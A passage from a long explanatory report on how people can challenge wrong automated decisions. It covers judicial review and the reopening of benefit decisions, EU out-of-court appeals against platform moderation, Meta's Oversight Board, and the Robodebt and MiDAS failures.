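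A lawyer for Pike would therefore look for a legal fault as well. English public bodies must take reasonable steps to find out what they need to know before they decide. Sales suggests that this duty could include a reasonable examination of the risks of bias in an automated system. By the same reasoning, an agency that knew two in every hundred matches were wrong and never called an employer might have broken the law. The lawyer would argue that the agency checked too little, not that it has the wrong woman. That argument would fail if the agency had made sensible checks and still made a mistake.

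### Jurisdictional error in Australia

An Australian who goes to court instead of the tribunal has to show jurisdictional error, a mistake so serious that the decision-maker exceeded its legal authority and the decision has no legal force. *The adequacy of judicial review* (Johnson and Harradine, 2024) lists examples such as asking the wrong question, ignoring relevant material and denying someone a fair procedure. The list also includes erroneous findings, but not every wrong finding qualifies. Justice Gerard Brennan wrote in *Waterford v Commonwealth* (1987) that there is "no error of law simply in making a wrong finding of fact".

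A judge who is sure the agency got the facts about Pike wrong would still have to find another error, such as the agency's failure to look at the attendance sheet. Pike would also have to show that the decision could realistically have been different if the agency had looked.

English courts have largely stopped asking which errors of law are jurisdictional. Oxford University Press's *Errors of law and control of fact-finding* quotes Lord Diplock's view that the 1969 *Anisminic* case abolished, for practical purposes, the distinction between jurisdictional errors of law and other errors of law. But in both countries, judges may decide a fact for themselves if the agency's power depends on it. The UK Supreme Court took this approach in 2009 to the ages of young asylum seekers, because councils had a duty to house those who were children.

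Much depends on the wording of the rule. If the regulations let the agency stop Pike's payments "if the claimant earned more than the limit", she can argue that a court must decide whether she did. If the wording is instead "if the agency is satisfied that the claimant earned more than the limit", a court will usually ask only whether the agency had a proper basis for being satisfied.

Automation may also make it unclear whether anyone has made a decision at all. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a taxpayer received a computer-generated letter that seemed to let him clear his debt with a single payment. He paid, and the tax office then said it had never agreed to waive the remaining interest. Most of the judges held that the letter was not a decision, because nobody had gone through the mental process of reaching one. Justice Duncan Kerr dissented, arguing that the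 legal definition of a decision had to change to account for automation.

If no official ever considered Pike's case, the majority's reasoning might leave her with nothing to challenge under Australia's main judicial review statute. The same reasoning might also help her, since an agency that never decided to stop her payments would struggle to explain what authority it had to stop them. Johnson and Harradine note that legislators increasingly avoid the problem with provisions that deem a computer's output to be a decision, but think the legal position still needs clarifying.

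### *Mathews v. Eldridge* and the cost of examining code

An American claimant can also argue that the Constitution entitled her to a better procedure. This is a complaint about process, but its strength depends largely on the risk of factual error.

George Eldridge lost his disability benefits in 1972 after officials reviewed his medical reports and his answers to a questionnaire. He could reply in writing beforehand but could have a hearing only after the payments had stopped. In *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the Supreme Court held that this procedure was enough. It told judges to weigh the private interest at stake, the risk of a mistake under the existing procedure and how far an extra safeguard would reduce it, and the government's interest, including the cost of the safeguard. The Court considered medical reports a fairly reliable basis for decisions and gave limited weight to the reversal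 rates that the two sides disputed.

Pike could use the test to ask for a telephone call to the employer before payments stop. If each call cost $20, calling about all 50,000 matches would cost $1 million a year. If the calls caught 900 of the 1,000 mistakes, at $3,000 each, they would save claimants $2.7 million. Holding a $200 hearing before every stoppage would cost $10 million, more than three times the $3 million that all the mistakes cost claimants. Judges don't do the sum this literally, but on these figures the test supports requiring the call and not the hearing.

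Citron objects that the test weighs the whole cost of analysing software against one claimant's loss. She contrasts that cost with the cost of hearings in *Goss v. Lopez* (1975), where the Court refused to require full hearings for short school suspensions. Hearings for the nine students in that case would have been cheap, but every later suspension would have needed one too. The expert's $50,000 fee for analysing the matching rule doesn't rise with each new case. It comes to $1 for each of this year's matches, and once a programmer has fixed the fault, next year's claimants benefit at almost no extra cost.

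Citron wants judges to count the benefits across all the decisions the software will make. They may be able to do so within the *Mathews* test, which requires them to consider the risk of error in "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions". Her assumption that repairs cost almost nothing to repeat is less secure. It fits an unlawful rule that a programmer can delete, but Pike's agency might have to collect and check identity numbers every year, and a stricter matching rule would miss some real overpayments.

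In *Parratt v. Taylor* (1981), prison staff lost materials that a prisoner had ordered by post. The Court accepted that being able to sue for compensation afterwards was enough, because the loss was an accident. The government could make a similar argument about software mistakes. Citron answers that no one could have held a hearing before a random loss, whereas officials can expect software to go wrong, and Pike's agency had estimated how often it would.

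### Reopening a final decision

Most of these routes have deadlines, and Pike may have missed them all. If so, she would need somebody to reopen a final decision.

The easiest mistakes to correct are slips, where a document fails to record what the decision-maker meant. An English court can correct an accidental slip in its judgment at any time. If an official had decided to continue Pike's payments but typed "stop", a similar power would solve her problem. That power wouldn't help with a bad match, because the agency meant to stop paying the woman whose file it had open.

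New evidence is a more promising route. English courts start from *Ladd v Marshall* (1954), which requires new evidence to be credible, likely to have an important influence on the result, and impossible to have obtained earlier with reasonable diligence. The hospital's letter easily meets the first two requirements. The agency would argue that Pike could have asked for it during the fourteen days, and whether that is fair depends partly on whether the notice named the hospital. According to Casemine, the judges in *E* accepted that courts could relax these requirements in exceptional public law cases. They also said that a tribunal should reopen its own decision only where there is a risk of serious injustice.

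The UK Supreme Court held in *Takhar v Gracefield Developments* (2019) that someone seeking to set aside a judgment for fraud generally need not show that she couldn't have discovered the fraud sooner. The law is therefore more forgiving to a claimant who was slow to discover a deception than to one who was slow to discover an honest mistake, even if both lost the same amount of money. Nobody lied about Pike, so the more forgiving rule does not apply to that case.

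Many agencies can also reconsider their own decisions. The US Social Security Administration can reopen a disability insurance decision within a year for any reason, within four years for good cause, such as new and material evidence, and at any time in cases of fraud. It can also correct an unfavourable decision at any time if the error is obvious from the evidence it originally considered. Under rules like these, Pike would have four years to seek reopening based on the hospital's letter, but the agency wouldn't have to reopen her case. The Supreme Court held in *Califano v. Sanders* (1977) that courts generally can't review a refusal to reopen, so a claimant with conclusive evidence may still depend on an official's willingness to look at it.

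Britain's benefits department can revise a decision at any time if it arose from an official error that nobody outside the department materially contributed to. A mistaken match might count as such an error, particularly if the attendance sheet was already in the file.

A decision can be easier to reopen when the error was one of process. In *Minister for Immigration v Bhardwaj* (2002), an Australian tribunal upheld the cancellation of a student's visa without hearing from him, because the member deciding the case never saw a message that he was ill and wanted a postponement. When the tribunal discovered this, it held a hearing and decided in his favour. The High Court ruled that the first decision had no legal force because the student had not had a chance to put his case, so the tribunal was free to decide again. A tribunal that listened carefully to Pike but got her wages wrong could not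 have used that reasoning.

### Whether judicial review can reach automated decisions

Ferrari Zumbini compared countries from Estonia to China and found no legal system that exempts automated decisions from court review. She thinks the outcome in practice depends on whether people know that an algorithm was involved and can get the information to challenge it, whether judges have technical help, whether procedural rules allow for technical evidence and trade secrets, and whether suitable remedies exist. She also sees an emerging right to challenge the algorithm as well as the decision.

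Sales believes that English courts can do much by adapting the tools they have. Public bodies already have a duty of candour, which requires them to give the court a full account of the relevant facts, and he would apply it before a claim begins. He would also have judges extend the usual three-month time limit more readily. Where there are signs of a systemic fault, he suggests that the public body should have to explain how its system works, because it has information the claimant lacks. Pike would benefit greatly from this last change.

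It might do less for the other people whom the software wrongly matched. Sales is wary of asking courts to decide whether a whole system carries an unacceptable risk of unfairness, because he thinks they are badly equipped to assess the statistics and could intrude on the government's role. He prefers test cases and group claims, and remedies that give a public body time to repair a generally effective system. His caution is understandable, but if a wrong match is not in itself unlawful, a court could review 1,000 of them a year and find every one lawful.

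Alshehri (2025), in *Challenges in Reviewing Automated Decision-Making in UK Administrative Justice*, is less confident about existing law. From her study of court cases, official reports and expert evidence, she concludes that a lack of transparency, gaps in regulation and a shortage of technical expertise hinder review. Claimants may have to pay for experts while the three-month time limit runs. She reports that some specialists think existing data protection and human rights law would be enough if public bodies applied it properly. Others, including the constitutional lawyer Andrew Le Sueur, want a new body of "digital law", and Alshehri agrees with them. Sales accepts that Parliament is best placed to say where automation is inappropriate, but he doubts that it will find the time, so he expects judges to decide case by case.

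Much of this debate concerns systems that are hard to understand, but Pike's judge could compare two identity numbers without technical help. More openness would help Pike discover the match, but a judge who agreed that it was wrong would still have to fit the mistake into the four conditions from *E* or find some other legal fault. A new statute requiring agencies to explain their software wouldn't remove that difficulty unless it also gave Pike an appeal on the facts.

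## What happens when outsiders review social media moderation decisions?

A judge reviewing Pike's case could give the agency orders, but could seldom decide whose wages the software had found. Social media users in the European Union, by contrast, can take a dispute to an outside body that looks at the post and decides whether the platform was right, but the platform doesn't have to follow its decision.

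### From a removed post to a court

In December 2025, a Czech photographer who takes artistic nudes challenged Facebook's removal of one of them. Blurring covered the model's nipples, in line with the rules of Facebook's owner, Meta, so a close look would have shown that the picture was allowed. The case, from Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026*, is a simple example of an appeal under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which sets out how online platforms must handle content and complaints.

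Under Article 17 of the Act, a platform that removes a post must send the user a statement of reasons that gives the facts and the rule behind the decision, discloses any use of automation and explains how to appeal. At this stage only the user checks the decision. A notice that mentioned adult nudity would have shown the photographer which rule Meta had applied, but not whether Meta had noticed the blurring. The Bundesnetzagentur (2026), the regulator that coordinates enforcement of the Act in Germany, received more than 2,000 complaints in 2025. Most were about inadequate reasons or about hard-to-use systems for reporting illegal content.

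Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain to the platform itself, free of charge. The platform must review the decision and may not rely on software alone to do so. The review can cover both the facts and the rule if the user has a way to raise them. In October 2025 the European Commission, which enforces the Act against the largest platforms, preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram did not let users add explanations or evidence to their appeals. If so, the photographer could have told Meta that it was wrong but couldn't have pointed to the blurring. HateAid (2025), a German organisation that supports people who face abuse online, tested both internal complaints and outside dispute settlement and reported serious deficiencies.

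Article 21 lets the user go to a dispute body that a national regulator has certified as independent and expert. Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026), in *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System*, counted eleven such bodies, all currently free to users. Appeals Centre Europe, the Dublin body that took the photographer's case, checks whether a decision fits the platform's own policies, including any exceptions the platform makes for human rights reasons. This is a limited merits review, since the reviewers don't consider whether Meta should have a rule about nipples. They also don't decide whether a post is illegal, although other bodies do, including Impress Dispute Resolutions (2026), which opened in September. The centre disagreed with Meta and recommended restoring the photograph for adults only, and Meta restored it in March 2026.

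Meta could have refused to comply. According to the European Commission's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act (DSA)*, these bodies can't impose a settlement, although platforms and users must deal with them in good faith. A user who wants to compel a platform has to go to a national court, which few people would do over one photograph. The court decides whether the platform broke the law or its contract with the user.

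### Winning because the platform sent nothing

In the year to March 2026, Appeals Centre Europe overturned 1,714 platform decisions and upheld 1,193 after reviewing the content, so it overturned 59 per cent of the decisions it could review. In another 7,378 cases, the platform didn't send the content needed for a review, so the centre made a default decision in the user's favour.

It makes sense to rule against a platform that doesn't respond, because the platform has the removed post and could otherwise win every dispute by not replying. Courts treat defendants who never appear in much the same way. But a default decision establishes only that the platform failed to send the material. If Meta had ignored the request for the photograph, the photographer could have won without anyone checking the blurring. A photographer who had blurred nothing could have won the same way.

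A court can also enforce a judgment against an absent defendant, but the centre's default decisions are not binding, so a platform can leave its original decision in place and avoid having an outsider examine it. The centre says that frustrated users write to it every week.

How often a dispute ends this way depends on what the user is challenging.

| What the user challenged | Decided by default | Decided after seeing the content | Share overturned when seen |
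|---|---|---|---|
| A suspended account | About 5,000 | Fewer than 150 | 35% |
| A removed post | About 1,200 | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| A post the platform left online | About 1,100 | More than 2,100 | 63% |

The figure of 5,000 is an estimate, calculated by subtracting the other two kinds of default from the total. Much of the difference between the rows comes from whether reviewers can see the evidence without the platform's help. If a post is still online, the user can send them a link, but if it has been removed, they need the platform to provide it.

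Disputes over suspended accounts have gone worst. The centre began accepting them in June 2025, and they quickly became its most common type of dispute. The centre asks the platform for the last post that supposedly broke the rules. Some platforms have replied that they can't find the post, and others have sent something of little use, such as the text of the user's profile. Some have argued that Article 21 doesn't cover suspensions for repeated violations, but the centre says it does. Meta sent the requested content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes about Facebook and Instagram accounts.

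If the 5,000 defaults divided like the suspensions the centre examined, about 1,750 users had a good case and 3,250 did not. The real split could be very different, because the platforms in effect chose which cases the reviewers saw. Restoring every account would probably bring back many people the platforms were right to ban, while restoring none would leave others locked out by mistake. Someone therefore still needs to decide these users' cases, even though they already have a ruling in their favour.

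Default rulings are stranger when the complaint is about a post that the platform left up. The user who wins wants the post removed, and the person who wrote it has no part in the dispute. If the platform obeyed the ruling, it would delete that person's post even though no outside reviewer had read it.

User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, has had similar trouble getting material. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports that User Rights found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4 per cent of the proceedings covered by its 2025 report. But where it needed platforms to supply content they had restricted, it decided 66 per cent of cases on the basis that information was missing, nearly all of them in the user's favour. In cases where it carried out a substantive legal review, it rejected the platform's view 72.1 per cent of the time. This figure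 is the better guide to what its reviewers thought of the decisions they examined. Eder and Russo work for User Rights, and their co-authors work for a company that sells moderation software and advice.

### What platforms do with the rulings

A user's chance of getting a post back depends heavily on which platform removed it. Eder and colleagues report that TikTok handled content in line with User Rights' conclusion in almost 90 per cent of cases, while Meta's platforms did so in about 13 per cent. Those figures include cases that the platform won, where it had nothing to change. User Rights also found that complainants finally got what they wanted in 69 per cent of cases at TikTok, 53 per cent at LinkedIn and under 7 per cent at Meta's platforms.

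Some platforms reverse their decisions before there is a ruling. User Rights starts each case by sending the platform the complainant's explanation and inviting it to reconsider, and platforms changed their decision at that stage in 35.8 per cent of completed cases. The share was over half at one platform and around 2 per cent at another. These early reversals suggest that when someone at the platform reads a complaint, it often contains enough information for them to find the mistake.

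Appeals Centre Europe has less information about compliance, because platforms don't consistently report what they did with its decisions. It sent them more than 1,000 decisions in disputes brought by three organisations that monitor hate speech, and knew of only a handful that platforms had carried out. After the centre found that a Romanian user's post was not hate speech, TikTok followed its recommendation to restore the post and remove the strike, or penalty mark, from the user's account. If TikTok had restored only the post, the strike could still have counted against the user the next time TikTok considered a ban.

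Platforms also have objections. In the centre's first ten months, YouTube sent it no content, and the centre decided only 29 of 343 eligible disputes. The news report *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes* quotes a YouTube spokesperson as saying that the centre "has not put in place the privacy safeguards necessary" for sharing users' data. YouTube added that it had its own appeals system. The privacy objection has some merit, since a removed video may show people who never agreed to let a company in Dublin watch it. But YouTube and the centre later signed a data-sharing agreement and YouTube started sending content, so the problem seems to have been negotiable. They still disagree about comments, which YouTube says the Act doesn't cover.

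Another objection, from Sullivan and colleagues, is that platforms pay the dispute bodies' costs whichever side wins, and that these fees reward bodies for deciding many cases instead of deciding them well. If a body can charge for a default, that must be among the cheapest rulings to produce. But it is hard to sympathize with a platform that makes this complaint about defaults, because it could prevent most of them by sending the posts.

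The system has kept growing. Appeals Centre Europe counted 43,000 disputes in the year to September 2026, according to its *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026). EconoTimes' *EU Appeals Center Finds Rule Breaches in 86% of 1,000+ Scam Cases* (2026) reports that the centre overturned 74 per cent of the nearly 5,000 decisions where it saw the content. Scams that platforms had left online explain only a little of the rise from 59 per cent, since the rate would still be about 71 per cent without them. These figures don't measure how often platforms are wrong overall, because they come from people who chose to complain.

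The centre still knows little about whether platforms follow its rulings. On 4 December 2026, the European Commission opened a call for evidence for its evaluation of the Act, which will cover internal complaints and dispute settlement (The Brussels Times, *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes*, 2026).

### When Meta reverses itself

Meta does accept binding rulings from another outside body, the Oversight Board, which it set up to review decisions on its platforms and which began taking cases in 2020. The Board hears appeals from users around the world but selects only a few. Sometimes Meta reverses a decision as soon as the Board asks about it. The Board may then publish a summary decision, which analyzes Meta's original decision, according to the Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions*. A panel of Board members approves the summary decision without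 inviting public comments, and it sets no precedent.

Two Ethiopian cases show how this works. In June 2025 the Oromo Liberation Front (OLF), a political party that seeks self-determination for Ethiopia's largest ethnic group, announced that it had regained its headquarters in Addis Ababa. Two Facebook users shared the press release, and Meta removed both posts under its policy against supporting dangerous organisations. According to the Oversight Board's *Press Release by the Oromo Liberation Front* (2026), the OLF once fought the government, which took it off the country's terrorist list in 2018. Its former armed wing refused to disarm and was added to the list in 2021.

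Both users appealed to the Board and explained that the OLF was a legally registered party. When the Board raised the cases, Meta found that it had confused the party with a similarly named group on its list of violent organisations. Meta restored both posts, and the Board published its decision in February 2026.

This is the same kind of mistake that led to Joan Pike losing her benefit. Whoever looked at the posts for the Board's inquiry could see it without new technology once they had a reason to check which organisation had issued the press release. The Board doesn't say whether software or a person made the original mistake, or why nobody at Meta noticed it sooner.

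Restoring the two posts was the right remedy for the two users, but it wouldn't help anyone else whose post sharing the press release had been removed. Reviewing those cases again would help only if the reviewers knew that the OLF was not the banned group. Like Pike's agency, Meta would also need to correct the source of the confusion and look for other people affected by it.

The Oversight Board repeated some earlier requests in these cases. It wants Meta to explain how it measures the accuracy of its human reviewers and automated systems under this policy. Meta has said it conducts audits but declined to publish its methods. The Board had also asked Meta to regularly check a statistically representative sample of automated removals, so that it could reverse mistakes and learn from them. The Board believes Meta never addressed that request.

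Meta presents such reversals as straightforward corrections. After a decision about an Instagram post celebrating older lesbians' love stories, The Advocate quoted a company statement saying that Meta had reviewed the post again when the Board raised the case and found it had removed the post in error. Meta also reverses decisions to leave content up. Another summary decision by the Oversight Board describes an antisemitic image that Meta initially left up but removed after the Board contacted it. Users whose appeals the Board doesn't select won't get the same attention.

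### An account ban the Board upheld

On 4 June 2026, the Oversight Board agreed with Meta's 2025 decision to permanently disable an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers, but found much wrong with how Meta had gone about it. The Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) recounts that two of the account's posts showed a female journalist with a bullseye over her face. She complained to people she knew at Meta. The first time they passed her complaint on, Meta removed a different post that insulted her. The second time, Meta found the threats and disabled the account.

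The Board had no doubt that the posts were credible threats to shoot the journalist and that a permanent ban was proportionate. It also agreed with Meta's removal of three other posts. But a journalist without friends at Meta would have had no way to get the threats reviewed. The Board thought the delay was unfair to the account's owner too, because earlier penalties might have given him more chances to change his behaviour.

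He would have had trouble finding out what the penalties were. Meta can ban an account immediately for a serious enough violation, or once its strikes reach a threshold. According to one of Meta's public pages, a 30-day restriction on creating content may follow five strikes, but according to another, it may follow ten. On Instagram, the only penalty between removing a post and disabling the account is a temporary ban on live broadcasts, which only users with more than 1,000 followers can make. The Board suggested making accounts read-only temporarily.

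The outcome was right, so nobody needed to restore the account or decide the case again. The Board's criticisms were about fixing the system, and they matter most to people Meta has banned by mistake. More than 750 people and organisations sent comments that met the Board's terms. Many said Meta had wrongly accused them of posting child sexual exploitation content. Others said Meta had rejected their appeals within moments. The Board treats these comments as anecdotal, and Meta may have banned some of these people for good reason, but a rejection within moments suggests that no one read the appeal.

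In response, the Board said that an appeal is ineffective if it reruns the same automated process with the same inputs. It wants users to be able to give written reasons and platforms to prioritize human review of borderline cases. It made no formal recommendations because this was a pilot, its first decision on a permanent ban. AndroGuider's *Meta's Oversight Board Calls for Transparency and Due Process in Account Bans* (2026) reports that Meta welcomed the ruling, noted that the Board had upheld the ban, and promised to review the Board's proposals before giving an initial response.

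The strike system also makes it harder for the European dispute bodies to review bans. Appeals Centre Europe asks for the last post before a ban, but a ban for repeated violations also depends on the earlier strikes. If the last post broke the rules but three of the earlier strikes were mistakes, a reviewer who saw only that post would uphold a ban that the user didn't deserve.

When the June decision came out, the Board's rules did not let banned users appeal to it over lost accounts. Meta had referred that case, and it also referred the next one, which the Board announced on 2 December. The Oversight Board's *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026) describes an Instagram account with a racial slur in its name and a profile picture of Romanian fascist and authoritarian leaders. According to Meta, the account had posted nothing else. The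 Board has said it expects to make formal recommendations in later account cases, so this case may produce some. But a company is more likely to refer a ban it finds difficult than one it has failed to recognise as a mistake, and the people who wrote to the Board mostly complained about mistakes.

### Single cases and error rates

Even a quick correction can come too late. On 17 October 2026, while the anti-Trump movement No Kings was holding thousands of events across the United States, its Instagram account went offline for about 90 minutes. Legum (2026), in *Meta shuts down "No Kings" account during major anti-Trump protest*, reports that the group couldn't post anything new until after five that afternoon. Meta called the suspension an error and said that very frequent posting can trigger its automated systems. A protest group is likely to post very frequently on the day of its protest,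 so posting frequency was a poor signal in this case.

Appeals Centre Europe takes 65 days on average to issue a decision. Meta restored the No Kings account much faster than that, but the group had already lost the afternoon. A check before the suspension would have been more useful. The co-chairs of the Oversight Board (2026) said that Meta's systems for preventing mistakes should have caught the error. They asked why the account wasn't in cross-check, a programme in which Meta can have a person review action against important accounts before taking it.

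In *Governing Online Speech* (2021) and *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022), the legal scholar Evelyn Douek argues that platforms make so many decisions that some are bound to be wrong, and that trying to avoid one kind of mistake usually leads to more of another. Pike's agency faced the same trade-off when it chose its matching cut-off. On this view, regulators should look beyond single cases and ask which errors a platform has chosen to risk and how it designed the system that makes them. Correcting decisions about individual posts afterwards does little to change that system, and may make it look more accountable than it is.

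TikTok (2025) reported that it removed about 27.8 million pieces of content in the first half of 2025 and that, by its own calculation, its moderation was 99.2 per cent accurate. If that rate applies to the removals, about 220,000 of them were mistakes. Appeals Centre Europe received about 2,000 eligible disputes over removed content in a full year, from all the platforms it covers. Douek is clearly right that outside appeals on this scale can't correct more than a small fraction of the errors.

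It is less clear that an error rate can replace them. To calculate one, somebody has to know which decisions were wrong. If Meta had asked its reviewers to audit the two removals of OLF posts, and they too had mistaken the party for the banned group, they would have recorded both as correct. Meta discovered its mistake only because the users, who knew the party was not the banned group, appealed and the Board took up their cases.

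An overall accuracy rate can also hide a fault that affects a small group. Suppose a platform wrongly removed 3,000 posts in the Oromo language because of a confusion of this sort. Among 27.8 million removals, that would lower its accuracy by about a hundredth of a percentage point. Disputes can reveal such faults. The Slovak association digiQ sent Appeals Centre Europe posts that it considered hate speech, most of them in Slovak. Platforms' automated filters had missed the posts, or the platforms had never assessed them. The centre agreed with digiQ in 84 per cent of the cases where it could see the content. This gives an auditor good reason to sample Slovak posts next, though it doesn't prove that platforms moderate Slovak badly in general, because digiQ chose the posts.

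Douek's argument therefore supports the audits the Board has requested, and the appeals can help auditors decide what to look for. Outsiders would also need to see the results. The Oversight Board's co-chairs complained in their October statement that Meta often cites how many accounts it has removed or advertisements it has stored around elections, but has never published measures of how well its enforcement works.

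## Why did appeals fail to stop wrong decisions in benefits systems?

Meta can leave a photograph offline even after an outside reviewer sides with the photographer, but a benefits agency that loses before a tribunal has to obey the ruling, at least in that person's case. In the 2010s, hundreds of Australians won such cases against a scheme that calculated debts by computer, but the government kept sending the same kind of demand to hundreds of thousands of others. Agencies in Michigan and the Netherlands also wrongly demanded money for years, although people could appeal throughout.

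### How Robodebt invented income

Robodebt was the popular name for an Australian scheme to recover overpaid benefits. The pilot began in April 2015, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in 2023. Australians who work while on benefits report their earnings every fortnight, because their earnings in a fortnight affect their payment for it. Two government departments, treated here as one, ran software that compared those reports with the wages employers had declared to the tax office. The tax figures often covered a much longer period, so the software divided the total evenly among the fortnights in that period.

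For example, a woman might earn $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, lose her job, and spend the next 13 on benefits, truthfully reporting zero income each time. If the tax record shows only that she earned $26,000 over the year, averaging gives $1,000 for each of the 26 fortnights, including the 13 in which she had no wages. Under a simplified rule that cuts her benefit by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $100 a fortnight, the software would calculate that the department had overpaid her by $450 a fortnight, or $5,850 in all. The department also added a 10 per cent "recovery fee", which would bring the demand to $6,435, even though she owes nothing.

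As with Joan Pike's hospital wages, the record is accurate but the inference from it is false. Averaging does little harm to people who earn the same wage all year, but they seldom need benefits. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the Royal Commission, pointed out on Austaxpolicy that the method was especially unreliable for students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

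The department could have asked the employer when the woman worked. Kyrou (2024) explains in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* that before Robodebt, compliance officers picked out the cases where an overpayment looked most likely, then often asked the recipient and the employer for more information. Robodebt dropped that step. Recipients got an income figure and had to supply the details to contradict it. If they didn't reply, or the department found their explanation unsatisfactory, it assumed an overpayment and raised a debt. It could then deduct money from their current benefits, take their tax refunds or send in debt collectors.

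So the woman in the example would have to prove that she earned nothing in 13 particular fortnights, perhaps years earlier, by finding payslips for the fortnights when she did work. The department had no evidence about any single fortnight except her own report, which it had rejected.

Without the manual check, the department could raise debts much faster. *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (Carney, 2026) gives a rate of 20,000 debts a week, compared with 20,000 a year when officials calculated them. In total, the scheme raised 794,000 debts against 526,000 people. Some of them may have received too much, but the department couldn't tell from an average which ones had.

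### Authorised at the top

Officials could produce these debts by following the department's instructions. Kyrou recounts that in December 2014 the department's lawyers advised that averaging was inconsistent with the social security legislation, which required officials to use the income a person had actually received each fortnight. The proposal went ahead anyway. According to LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful*, the social services minister, Scott Morrison, signed a document in February 2015 that mentioned a possible need to change the law, and he agreed that officials should develop the proposal. It then went to the government's expenditure committee and to Cabinet, in a version that the Royal Commission later found misleading.

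A recipient who complained that staff had departed from the approved process would therefore have lost. The decisions followed that process but were wrong on both the facts and the law. The software assigned wages to fortnights in which people had earned none, and the legislation didn't allow officials to prove a debt this way except, Kyrou says, as a last resort in very rare circumstances. In November 2019, in a Federal Court case brought by a recipient, Deanna Amato, the government accepted that a debt based on averaging had no lawful basis. It stopped using averages as the sole basis for debts that month and ended the scheme in June 2020.

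Repaying and writing off debts cost $1.751 billion. Carney puts the total at $2.4 billion after a further settlement, which the Federal Court approved in June 2026.

### The rulings nobody could read

Long before Amato's case, people had been winning at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which could review both the facts and the law. At the first level, a tribunal member heard the recipient in private, usually with nobody from the department in the room, and the tribunal didn't publish the result. Either side could then ask for a second review, where both had to appear and the tribunal usually published the result.

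Between 2016 and 2022, members at the first level made 431 decisions questioning the use of averaging to prove income or a debt. In about 114 others, they accepted that averaging was appropriate in the circumstances. A minister's statement on the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission* page instead gives 424 cases, and Carney refers to around 210 decisions that ruled the scheme unlawful, which seems to be a narrower category.

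Terry Carney, a law professor who also sat on the tribunal, made the best known of these rulings in March 2017. He first ordered the department to answer specific legal questions and invited it to the hearing. The department did not attend, and its written submissions left two of the questions unanswered and didn't consider whether averaging was lawful. Carney held that averaged tax data could neither prove an overpayment nor create a debt in law, and he set the department's decision aside. He reached the same conclusion in four more cases.

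The department's lawyers decided there were no grounds to challenge his ruling. The department kept its method and treated the ruling as settling only one person's debt. It also did not mention the ruling to the tribunal in later cases, although Kyrou says its duties as a government litigant required it to. It justified this by saying that tribunal members disagreed with one another, so it was free to prefer the ones who accepted averaging.

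This argument has some merit in general. A tribunal ruling didn't bind other members as a court's ruling would, and an agency that changed course after every defeat would have to change back after the next win. But The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports the Royal Commission's finding that the 114 favourable decisions, unlike Carney's, didn't examine the legal rules that might make averaging unlawful. If the department had really thought the question was open, it could have asked for a second review and got an answer.

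The department seems to have avoided challenging adverse decisions because the rulings would have been public. Kyrou reports that in May 2018 somebody in the department recommended against a challenge because it would put averaging "squarely into the public arena" and might undermine the whole scheme. By quietly accepting each defeat, the department lost only the debt in that case and kept the rest. Other recipients had no way of knowing that the argument they needed had already succeeded.

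Few recipients reached the tribunal. Carney calculates that about one in every 2,000 of the wrong debts did, though the figure would be nearer one in 1,500 if each of the 545 decisions concerned one debt. Recipients first had to go through two rounds of review inside the department. The department also delayed issuing the formal final decision that people needed to appeal outside it, so some kept arguing with the department or gave up. Carney worked in the system he is judging, and the department ignored him, but the Royal Commission's staff searched the files by hand to find the cases behind his estimate.

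Ignoring the early rulings did a lot of harm. According to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023), there were about 220,000 reviews of recipients before 2017 and 929,000 from early 2017 onwards. Roughly four-fifths of the reviews began at about the time of Carney's first ruling or later. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) quotes the Federal Court judge who approved compensation in 2021 as saying that the government could have avoided the hardship by heeding the tribunal or appealing.

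### MiDAS and the unanswered questionnaire

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using MiDAS, the system whose fraud findings turned out to be mostly wrong. MiDAS compared what claimants said about their work and earnings with what employers reported, and sent the claimant a questionnaire when the two didn't match. A federal appeals court described the next steps in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019). The claimant had ten days to reply. If she didn't, or if the software classed her answers as signs of fraud, the system issued a fraud finding against her, in many cases without any human involvement.

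MiDAS also made a version of the averaging error. Employers reported wages by the quarter, which has 13 weeks, and the software could spread them evenly across those weeks. If someone earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, then lost his job and claimed benefits for the other eight, he would appear to have earned $500 every week and hidden his wages while claiming.

Even a real mismatch shows only that one of two records is wrong. Fraud also requires an intention to deceive, which MiDAS often inferred when claimants didn't answer a questionnaire. But the agency sent many of the questionnaires to online accounts that claimants no longer checked once they had found work. The penalty could be four times the overpayment, so someone accused of receiving $1,000 too much could owe $5,000 before interest.

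The state later reviewed its own fraud findings. It reversed 93 per cent of the first batch, which contained 22,427 findings made by computer alone, and 85 per cent of all the computer's findings. A person cleared of fraud might still have received too much money by mistake. But the agency's accusation of fraud, which was usually false, turned a $1,000 repayment into a $5,000 one.

An appeal could easily have corrected a finding like this, because the claimant only had to explain herself to someone who would listen. But claimants had 30 days to appeal, and those who hadn't seen the questionnaire might well not see the finding either. Some people learned of it when the state took their tax refund or part of their wages, after the deadline had passed.

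Grant Bauserman protested in time. The agency had demanded nearly $20,000 from him, and it seized his tax refunds before withdrawing the finding in 2015. He sued on behalf of others in the same position, arguing that the state had taken their property without a fair process. Michigan responded that he had missed another deadline, which required anyone suing the state to give notice within six months. It argued that this period had started when the agency sent the fraud notices, and a state appeal court agreed in 2017.

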